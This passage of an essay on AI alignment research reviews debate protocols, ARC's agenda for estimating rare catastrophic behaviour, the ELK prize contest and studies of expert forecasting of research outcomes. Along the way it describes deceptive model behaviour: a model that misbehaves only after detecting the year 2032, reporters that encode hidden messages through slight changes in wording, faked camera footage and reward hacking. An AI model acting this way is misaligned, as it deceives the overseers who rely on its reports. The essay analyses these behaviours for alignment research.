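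The experiments are mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the results were discouraging. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a good estimator can exist even if training doesn't find it, but it makes the repair less useful for now.

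Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on maths problems, with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped a weak judge more than advice from a single AI did, provided the judge was capable enough. Both teams used tasks such as maths, where researchers can check the answers, so their results are only weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

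### Whether the flaw was fatal

Barnes and Christiano refuted the hope that two evenly matched debaters could verify any conclusion supported by a step-by-step argument people can follow, however long the argument is. The flaw they found now looks fatal to that goal, because Li and colleagues have shown that no protocol of this kind can handle fragile arguments efficiently without a further assumption about human judgement. If the goal is only to check conclusions that rest on plenty of separate evidence, the flaw can be fixed, at least in theory.

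A strict critic could object that the 2025 repair narrowed the goal and also gave up debate's central idea, because the estimator doesn't argue for anything. UK AISI lists bringing back counterarguments as an open problem. Li and colleagues' protocol is closer to the original because the opponent again chooses what to dispute. Two AI systems still compete while a weaker judge decides, so it seems fair to call it a version of debate.

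Stopping in 2020 would have saved a moderate amount of work. Six people wrote the three theory papers that tried to repair recursive debate. Even if each had spent two years on it, which is probably an overestimate, that would be 12 person-years, about a quarter of what MIRI's entire research team worked from 2018 to 2020. The training experiments would add to this. Some of these people might also have made more progress on ways to trust what models learn from data, the alternative Barnes and Christiano had suggested.

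In return, the field would have lost a precise account of which arguments debate can check, and possibly a training method that already reduces cheating on maths problems. Nobody has shown that debate can oversee an AI on questions people can't check, so the direction may still fail. But given how little the research cost, stopping all work on debate in 2020 would probably have been a mistake.

Researchers were right to stop relying on debate for every kind of argument, and Barnes and Christiano helped them by stating which kinds their objection did not apply to. One kind was robust arguments, which stay correct unless they have many flaws. The later protocols require something very close to this, and Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that Barnes's original post had already discussed the need for stability.

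## ARC's heuristic explanations and a dispute that is still open

Barnes and Christiano objected to a version of debate that already had written rules and a proof. Critics of ARC, the organisation Christiano founded, have had a harder job because ARC was still working out its plan while they criticised it. Two of these critics had worked at ARC. One gives the full plan almost no chance of succeeding, and the other publicly withdrew his main objection.

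### Estimating how often a model will do something terrible

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen. Sampling, which means running the system on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes, is bad at finding rare events. If a model does something terrible on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. They have no chance if the dangerous inputs never come up in testing. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

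ARC hopes to get the answer by analysing the calculations inside the model. ARC researcher Eric Neyman explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025) why this could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, all three hold for about one output in 10^18. Discovering this by sampling alone would take roughly 10^18 runs, but someone who knows the structure needs only about 3 million, a million for each condition.

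Michael Winer, another ARC researcher, describes the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. Software would monitor a model during training and record structure as it appears. A second program would use this record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Nobody would have to read the record, which could be as large as the model and just as hard for a person to understand.

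### What a heuristic argument is

Half of all whole numbers are even, and a third are divisible by 3. If you know nothing else, you might guess that 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of them are both. The guess is correct, because those numbers are the multiples of 6.

The same method goes wrong for 4 and 6. It gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, but the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12, so the answer is 1/12. The estimate is too low because every number divisible by 4 or 6 is even, which makes the two properties tend to occur together. Once somebody points this out, you can fix the estimate. Half of all numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

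In a heuristic argument, you assume that things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then you correct your estimate. It isn't a proof, because there may be another connection nobody has noticed. ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of neural networks this way, using an explanation that points out the connections.

That only works if explanations exist. ARC's researchers believe that every surprising mathematical fact has one that isn't much longer than a statement of the fact. They call this the no-coincidence principle. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, but a short heuristic argument convinces most mathematicians that there are.

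ARC's researchers had less success with the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the researchers couldn't find a simple reason for it to be. To keep their principle, they have to believe that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts about the obstacles he saw. ARC had supported him in writing about its plans and recommended the posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

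Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves an election and American history, which you won't find by studying the network. So the explanation has to take some facts as given. But if any pattern in the data can be taken as given, so can "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and the explanation no longer helps anyone tell whether the model is pretending. Matolcsi didn't know where to draw the line, and he thought ARC kept putting the question off.

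At the time, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining important things, rather than draw a sharp line. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to design that score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that connected the two facts would normally be better. But if the score rewards such connections, the search may spend its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the question of whether the model is deceptive. The score would have to reward explaining only what the model understands, and Matolcsi doubted that this idea made sense. For example, ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it's hard to say what such a network understands.

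He also worried about explanations that rely on goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. Similarly, in ARC's thought experiment about the vault, somebody could explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants them to. That explanation would be true whether the AI was protecting the diamond or faking the footage.

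Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, and said that people at ARC usually put it at 10–20%. He was nervous about going so low, but wrote that if he chose a higher number just to avoid overconfidence, the stakes were so high that he would have to go back to work at ARC. This is a poor reason for choosing 0% over 1%, since the consequences of believing a number aren't evidence about whether it is right.

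Matolcsi also warned that he had never fully understood Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of the plan he was criticising, and that he could never describe it in a way that sounded right to them. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he wrote that either the direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year. Within minutes, friends who knew nothing about ARC could reach a question he couldn't answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour. Somebody who had discussed the details with him replied that such questions weren't the basics, and that people would have to examine the argument in depth to find out whether his objections were fatal.

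Matolcsi had 15 months of daily access to the people he disagreed with, which few critics get. If he still couldn't repeat their answers, the answers may have been too subtle for him, or ARC may not have had definite answers yet. A later comment by Christiano at least partly supports the second possibility. He said that ARC hadn't really had a clear view in 2025 of how to divide up the effort of explaining a model.

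Matolcsi did change one ARC researcher's mind. The researcher first replied that the work would be useful even without the full plan, as long as it produced a theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi asked what such a theory could be used for if it couldn't handle facts learned from data. After thinking it over and discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model with alignment problems will have learned from real data.

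### A critic who changed his mind

Another mathematician spent about three months at ARC on a work trial. He liked the people and much of their research, but he left thinking that ARC's central idea, a single language for both logical proofs and statistical guesses, was wrong. He agreed that simple patterns turn up in both mathematics and statistics, but he argued that they also turn up in the colours of cats, and nobody expects one theory to cover both statistics and cats. He thought ARC was defending a modest claim, that heuristic arguments are useful, but acting as if it had established a much bolder one.

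He published a partial retraction after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who helped him see why the no-coincidence principle mattered. His new argument was about circuits that turn one string of bits into another. Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits and outputs 5, and it never outputs 00000. If it gave a random output for each of its 1,048,576 possible inputs, the chance of never getting 00000 would be about 1 in 10^14,458. But it's easy to build such a circuit by fixing the last output bit at 1, and anyone who looks inside the circuit can see that this is why it never outputs 00000.

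Sometimes the reason is partly statistical. The last bit might depend on only three input bits, which have eight possible combinations. A random rule would output 1 for all eight with probability 1/256, which is unlikely but not absurd. So a complete account of why circuits do surprising things needs both logic and statistics, and he had been wrong to think ARC had no good reason to combine them.

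He kept several of his criticisms. Cryptographers can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour so well that nobody can find it without a secret key. He therefore didn't expect ARC's methods to catch deception that a model had hidden this way. He still thought ARC lacked exciting results and relied on misleading examples from number theory. He wanted less work on universal questions and more on particular systems.

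He also worried about why he had changed his mind. Sharing a mathematical language with Aaronson might have cleared up his confusion, but he might also have been deferring to Aaronson, whom he had always respected and wouldn't expect to hold silly views. He suspected both had played a part, and the possible deference embarrassed him.

The circuit argument is easy to check, so nobody else has to rely on Aaronson's reputation. It shows that ARC was asking a sensible question, but not that anybody can find explanations for a large neural network, which is what Matolcsi doubted. Still, Matolcsi had spent three months trying to find the best case for ARC's idea and missed a basic part of it. If ARC had stopped because of his objection, it would have been acting on a misunderstanding.

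### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself a more definite target for estimating a network's average output. If you estimate it from N random runs, the average squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is the claim that a "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in about the same computing time, given a good explanation of the network that isn't much longer than the network itself. ARC hasn't formally defined "mechanistic", but Winer describes it as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have.

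Neyman gives an example that makes this sound perverse. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but you try 100 inputs and get a 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method counts only the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. With 20 input bits, its estimate of the average is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the program always outputs 1, this estimate is terrible, and it stays terrible until somebody explains why the program does that. But ARC is worried about models that behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and for those models a hundred good results may be very weak evidence about the next one.

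An explanation could trivially satisfy the principle by stating the average. Neyman's version prevents this by requiring the explanation to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network. For practical use, ARC also wants to find the explanation during training, in about the time the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training a model, which Neyman considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

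### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's best result so far is about multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted total of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs that each follow the standard bell curve, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. It outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The total also follows the standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

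Deeper layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly and neurons that share inputs tend to vary together. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking numbers called cumulants from layer to layer. These include each neuron's average, how much it varies and how groups of neurons vary together. Tracking larger groups usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

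For networks with 256 neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues' best methods were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. They did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, one method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling would almost certainly have found no such events and estimated the probability as zero. With eight layers, however, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that they would do better again if the networks were wide enough.

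This is an achievement, but all these networks had random weights, so they had no learned structure to explain and the explanation could be left empty. Matolcsi's objections are about networks that do have structure to explain. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this was because their guarantees hold only for random networks.

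ARC had already tried related methods on small language models with one to four layers. Those methods beat simple sampling, but Hilton reported in *Low probability estimation* that the best methods that didn't look inside the model did better still. Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. ARC then moved to random networks and has since launched a public contest to improve its methods for them. Starting with an easier problem makes sense, but ARC still has to return to the harder problem of language models.

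### The 2026 reply

In 2026 a commenter who had recently returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, replied to Matolcsi's post. He thought ARC now had much clearer answers, but he wasn't sure Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

He agreed that the old plan had been frightening. ARC had expected to take some facts about computation as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, and it was unclear why it couldn't then take "the model tells the truth" as given too. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to work out how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a set of games. It would take facts as given only when they describe data from outside, and it would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". It wouldn't accept "this model always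 behaves well", because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

This gives Matolcsi the line he asked for, but ARC now has to explain far more. Christiano acknowledged that the change made the agenda look much more ambitious and shifted the difficulty to its earlier steps.

He also thought ARC no longer needed to divide its effort between different parts of an explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of roughly the same size that covers everything the network has learned. The estimating program could run for longer to work out unimportant details when it needed them. But ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to include. Christiano would include whatever is needed to predict how well the model does in training, since that should cover anything the model could have learned. So Matolcsi's worry about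 wasted effort now applies to describing the data, and nobody has tested Christiano's answer.

Christiano largely agreed with Matolcsi about explanations that rely on goals. If an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods won't guarantee that the new one is aligned. He regards aligning the new AI as a separate problem, which the first AI would face just as human researchers do.

### What ARC still doesn't have

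ARC needs a way to describe the structure that training puts into a network, but Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He says ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though he thinks the problem has become a series of well-defined technical questions. ARC has also barely considered what a model should be aligned to.

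The largest gap is in mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. In the vault example, it should reveal that the diamond only looks safe because somebody hacked the cameras. Winer thinks this would solve both deception and cheating for reward. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say even roughly how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but for now they are mostly working on other things.

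Even the people who know a research direction best can misjudge which part of it will hold them up. ARC once expected less trouble with checking whether a behaviour happened because of a particular explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier account of its plan, ARC described finding the explanations as the main technical risk. It considered the checking very difficult too, but expected significant progress on it within six months.

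### What would count against the direction

Christiano describes ARC's approach as two bets in *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 announcement that he was returning as executive director. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

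It would be very hard to show that some behaviour has no explanation, because ARC can always say that nobody has found it yet, as it does with the Hadamard conjecture. The claim that explanations don't require too much computing is much easier to test. Researchers could train a small network to find the second-largest number in a list, and use about as much computing to explain it as to train it. They could then ask random questions about the network and compare ARC's estimates with those from sampling, given the same computing time.

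If sampling still outperformed ARC's method on several simple tasks after a year of serious attempts, that would be strong evidence against the direction. ARC couldn't attribute the failure to messy real-world data, since these tasks don't use any. Christiano expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail in well-defined settings like these. It would also be a bad sign if the explanations worked but took much longer to produce, relative to training, as the networks grew. If explaining a network took twice as long as training it, but 200 times as long for a network 100 times larger, the method would be useless for the models ARC cares about.

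Matolcsi said in advance what would impress him. If ARC explained one network doing one task, he would want to look closely at the method before changing his mind much. If a single method explained several networks doing different tasks, he would be extremely surprised and start to hope it could work on realistic models. He and Christiano disagree about whether ARC's chance of success is 0% or 10%, but they would both learn a lot from the same experiment. ARC could make the result harder to dispute by naming the tasks, the computing budget and a deadline before it starts.

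## How well early judgements of research predict its results

Matolcsi and Christiano both published their odds of ARC succeeding while ARC was still doing the work, and they roughly agree on which experiment would change their minds. If critics and defenders did this routinely, someone could eventually count how often early objections turn out to be right.

### What a fair test would need

Testing how well early judgements predict results would require critics to record dated verdicts before anyone knew how the work would turn out. Researchers would then have to pursue the directions anyway, including the ones the critics called hopeless, because abandoned work leaves no results to check the verdicts against. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on a specific measure of success, such as finding at least nine of the ten faults that another team has hidden in a model.

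The test would also have to be very large. Suppose 5% of directions are workable. Critics would need to judge 400 directions to include about 20 workable ones. If they rejected four of those 20, their measured wrong-stop rate would be 20%, but the true rate could easily be between 6% and 44%. In the earlier example of a method worth 2,400 person-months, early stopping was worthwhile only if the rate was below about 7.4%. That threshold falls within the range, so even after 400 directions, nobody could be sure whether the critics had done more good than harm.

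Nobody is likely to fund hundreds of projects that critics consider hopeless just to measure how often the critics are right. The available evidence meets only some of these conditions.

### ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make a model honestly report what it knows, as in the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault. The rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features of a situation in which every method ARC had thought of would fail. For example, the AI's model of the world might be far more complicated than any human's, and it might be impossible to discover that somebody had hacked the cameras, even with further investigation. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that would work despite all nine features, or explain why some of them were impossible.

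The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to *ELK prize results*. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea it hadn't considered, but nobody won that much.

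Of the 29 winning entries that ARC listed by strategy, 16 proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI. An honest reporter's answers should help the second AI because they contain information about what is really happening in the vault. But a dishonest reporter could hide that information in its wording, for example by writing "the diamond is safe" when the door is open and "the diamond remains safe" when it is shut. The second AI could learn this code while the human still believed something false.

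In *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising unnecessary variation in the answers, which should discourage simple codes. They accept that this doesn't deal with subtler ones. For instance, a reporter could encode information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

Other strategies also had standard counterexamples. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were sensitive to what was really happening, but a dishonest reporter could vary its answers at random. Another entrant proposed penalising a reporter for changing its answer abruptly when the AI's internal state had barely changed. But if the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change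 its answer abruptly.

ARC could group about 90% of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeated them. It had already considered most of these approaches and was surprised by how often entrants had the same ideas. This supports part of the fail-fast argument, because an experienced critic has often seen the idea before.

However, a proposal that matches a known counterexample may still work, because ARC judged the proposals on paper, against situations that it said "may or may not come up in practice". ARC also had to be more pessimistic to defeat some of the better entries. It called the subtler hidden codes a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and it wasn't sure that its counterexample to another strategy, which compresses the AI's internal state before the reporter sees it, would be computationally feasible. The contest measured how well people could meet ARC's worst-case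 standard, so it can't tell us how often methods that miss the standard would fail in real systems.

The Alignment Research Center, which judged the contest, acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest and, no doubt, made plenty of mistakes. One prize-winner argued in the comments that the counterexample for hidden codes didn't defeat their proposal.

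Another exchange in the comments went better. An entrant had suggested training many reporters, testing them on strange inputs and picking out the unusual ones, since honest reporters should be rarer than dishonest ones. Somebody replied that there are exponentially many ways to be dishonest, so a huge number of dishonest reporters would be unusual too. The entrant thought about it and decided the idea was a dead end. Neither had data on real reporters, but the entrant could check the objection by reasoning alone, without having to trust the person who made it.

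### Soares's verdicts on named directions

In 2022, Soares published his reactions to about a dozen alignment plans. He judged them mainly by whether they dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He thought most of the plans missed this problem or assumed it would not arise.

These verdicts have dates and names, so people can at least try to score them. But Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans in important ways. He had made up most of the dialogues and hadn't shown most of them to the people they depicted, because that would have delayed the post.

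One of the research directions Soares criticised was eliciting latent knowledge. He expected any system for reading an AI's knowledge to fail just as the AI's abilities increased sharply, because the AI might invent concepts that the system couldn't interpret. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, where somebody might understand the visual cortex very well and still be unable to interpret the scans when humans started doing abstract mathematics. Four years later, Friedl and colleagues proved that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. This counts against some of the methods Soares doubted, but the theorem doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, so he could be right that they fail but wrong about the reason. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals, which he doubted just as much.

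Soares was friendlier to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wanted people to put more effort into it, but he doubted that it would ever let them understand an alien mind well enough to change its goals, and he thought researchers were aiming at much easier targets. By 2025, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Nanda's team had pivoted to what Nanda calls pragmatic interpretability. That fits Soares's doubts fairly well but doesn't confirm them, since a team can reasonably choose an easier target even if the harder one is possible. If anybody had stopped because of those doubts, the field would have lost tools that Soares thought were worth building.

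Soares's clearest prediction was about natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will use many of the same concepts because those concepts are useful in the world they share. If this is true, people might be able to find an AI's concept of a diamond and get the AI to pursue diamonds. Soares didn't believe the key hypothesis in the form the plan needed, and he didn't expect the work to succeed. But he was delighted that somebody was attacking the right problem. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas like this one, he would start to think the odds were good. If each agenda had an independent 2% chance of working, for example, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did.

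Results from ordinary models probably can't settle the main dispute. Soares complained that people expected to change their minds if language models turned out to be bad at ethical questions, even though his view didn't predict that the models would be bad at them. He didn't expect people to get much more evidence before the sharp left turn than they already had. He may be right, but if a critic's verdict leads to few predictions that anybody can check beforehand, nobody can use it to test the critic's judgement.

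Other experienced critics disagree with him. His colleague Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everybody in June 2022, and Christiano replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agreed that many projects meant to help with alignment don't make progress on the key difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to infer that, because people must get alignment right on the first critical try, they can't learn anything useful from experiments before it. He also thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training an AI, because developers can deliberately shape the training. He considered animal breeding a better analogy, and one that suggests a much more tentative conclusion.

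These disagreements affect which projects each of them would stop. Testing methods on today's models is one of the best things a researcher can do if earlier experiments teach people a lot, but most of that work is a distraction if they teach very little. A newcomer who asks only whether experts think an idea is doomed could get opposite answers from two people who have thought about alignment for many years.

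### Ideas scored before and after the work

Research on other subjects comes closer to a fair test of early judgements. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out 43 research ideas that other people, all experts, had already scored. All the ideas were about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, and six were about safety. Human researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and a language model wrote the other 24.

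The experimenters assigned each idea at random to somebody interested in the topic, so participants couldn't pick the ideas they liked. The 43 participants each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper about their results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central idea. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know whether an idea came from a person or a model, wrote 181 reviews.

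| | Overall score before | Overall score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.158 |
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.092 |

Before the work was done, reviewers preferred the AI ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell by about two points out of 10, clearly more than the human ideas' scores did, and ended up slightly below the human ideas. That final difference could easily be due to chance if each idea is treated as one data point.

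The correlations matter more for judging early objections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first scores ranked the ideas perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict the final scores. On these figures, the first scores explain about 2.5% of the variation in the final scores of the human ideas. For the AI ideas, higher first scores went with slightly lower final scores.

The samples are too small to show that early scores are worthless. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.158 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores are also opinions about short papers, and different reviewers would have given somewhat different ones. This noise makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The ideas were all new ways to prompt language models, and these may be harder to rank than ideas with more obvious flaws.

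The reviewers' comments help explain why their first scores predicted the results so poorly. Before the work, reviewers tended to assume the method would succeed and ask how exciting that would be. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Afterwards, reviewers noticed that methods barely beat simple alternatives, cost too much to run or came with inadequate comparisons.

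Some of these problems could have been found at the start, in a few minutes, by looking up the datasets involved. One AI idea relied on ethical dilemmas from a dataset that didn't exist, and another needed social information about speakers that its two chosen datasets didn't contain. Both problems were easy to fix, because the participants could drop those datasets and carry on. So a critic could have correctly identified either problem and still been wrong to reject the idea because of it.

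### Picking the better of two ideas

Choosing between two ideas should be easier than scoring each one out of 10. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts descriptions of two methods from the same published paper and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts judged 45 pairs in their own areas of NLP. Five experts judged each pair, and each judgement took about nine minutes.

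The experts' majority judgement was right for 22 of the 45 pairs of ideas, or 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. Even the best expert in each area, chosen after the answers were known, got only 60%. The experts did especially badly when the more mathematically complicated idea was the worse one.

Wen and colleagues also found that each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Most of that agreement would be expected even if the experts had known nothing, because an expert's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people each toss a coin, each of them matches the majority about 69% of the time on average.

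With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such a panel could plausibly be as high as 63%. The pairs also came from published papers, so the test left out the worst ideas. Critics might be much better at telling a hopeless idea from a reasonable one than at ranking two reasonable ones.

Training can make AI systems better at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. Its accuracy was 64.4% on the experts' pairs, 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, mostly taken from the study of the 43 projects. The standard models they tried did no better than chance. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a much smaller model reached 77.1% after similar training with a dataset of 11,488 pairs.

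Two studies from October 2026 tested AI systems that both propose and judge experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts by a factor of 2.3 on a measure of how efficiently a researcher's choices use a computing budget. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the tasks gave quick feedback. Nobody could predict these results perfectly, because two correct programs for the same experiment can score differently.

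Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked six models to propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent NLP papers. A separate system then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones the models had ranked last. This is unusually close to pursuing every direction regardless of how the models ranked it. The models' favourites matched the most valuable experiments more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they did so more often than the experiments each model had proposed first. Other AI models judged which experiments were valuable, so their mistakes would also affect the result.

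AI critics learn from past outcomes, and methods meant for systems nobody can check have hardly any. The critics might therefore become useful sooner for alignment work that produces quick results. In Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals, even experienced researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

### Reviewers of papers and grants

Reviewers of finished papers have more to go on, but they also disagree often. The machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS tested this in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If each had accepted a random 22.5% of the papers, which is close to the real acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35%. One committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in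 2021 with 882 papers and got a similar result, which Wen and colleagues give as 75.8% agreement.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often the papers had been cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

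Of the evidence here, this most favours early stops, because a critic who wants to end a direction only has to recognise bad ones. But the reviewers had finished papers with results, whereas an early critic may have only a paragraph.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average, the papers that editors and reviewers liked less later got fewer citations. But the journals rejected all 14 of the papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

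The journals rejected more than nine manuscripts in ten, so a lottery would also have had a good chance of rejecting all 14. The editors could therefore have missed every one of these exceptional papers without being worse than chance at spotting them. It was still a serious mistake by the study's measure if most of the value of research comes from a few exceptional results. The authors could send their papers to another journal, which a researcher who abandons a direction in its first week can't do because there is no paper yet.

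Two studies of research grants seem to contradict each other. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that when a proposal's score was one standard deviation worse, the funded research received about 15% fewer citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion, which they put in their title, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*.

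Much of the difference comes from which grants they looked at. Fang and colleagues kept only the proposals that reviewers had placed in the best fifth, because the agency now rarely funds worse ones. Within that group, the scores barely helped predict results. Similarly, height matters a lot for success at basketball in the general population, but much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Reviewers may be able to tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not the fifth-best from the fifteenth-best.

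Neither study can show what the rejected proposals would have produced, because they were never funded. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research is correct. A correct explanation of why a popular method will fail may get very few citations, while a fashionable paper that turns out to be wrong can get thousands.

### Why slightly better judgement is worth so much

Scannell and Bosley (2016) studied a similar problem in drug discovery. Companies had become far faster at making and testing molecules, but each new drug cost more to develop than before. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, they argued that a screen's speed matters much less than its predictive validity, the correlation between how well a molecule does in the screen and how well it works in patients. In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 could help more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules.

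A simplified version shows why. Suppose the true quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, and a critic scores 100 ideas and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 random scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the critic's scale. But the idea's true quality is only expected to be the correlation times that much above average:

expected quality of the chosen idea = correlation × expected highest score

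If a critic's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with results, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas, which scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, is expected to be 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 standard deviation better than average. A critic with a correlation of 0.3 would need a highest score of about 3.3 to do equally well, which takes about 1,400 ideas. The highest score rises very slowly as the number of ideas grows, so looking at more ideas is a poor way to make up for bad judgement.

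In Si and colleagues' study, early scores for the human ideas had a correlation of 0.158 with their final results. Picking the best of 100 ideas with that accuracy gives one about 0.4 standard deviations above average. If a two-week pilot had a correlation of 0.5 with the final result, running it on only ten ideas and choosing the best would give one about 0.77 standard deviations above average. So a team may do better to test ten ideas briefly than to ask an expert for a first impression of 100.

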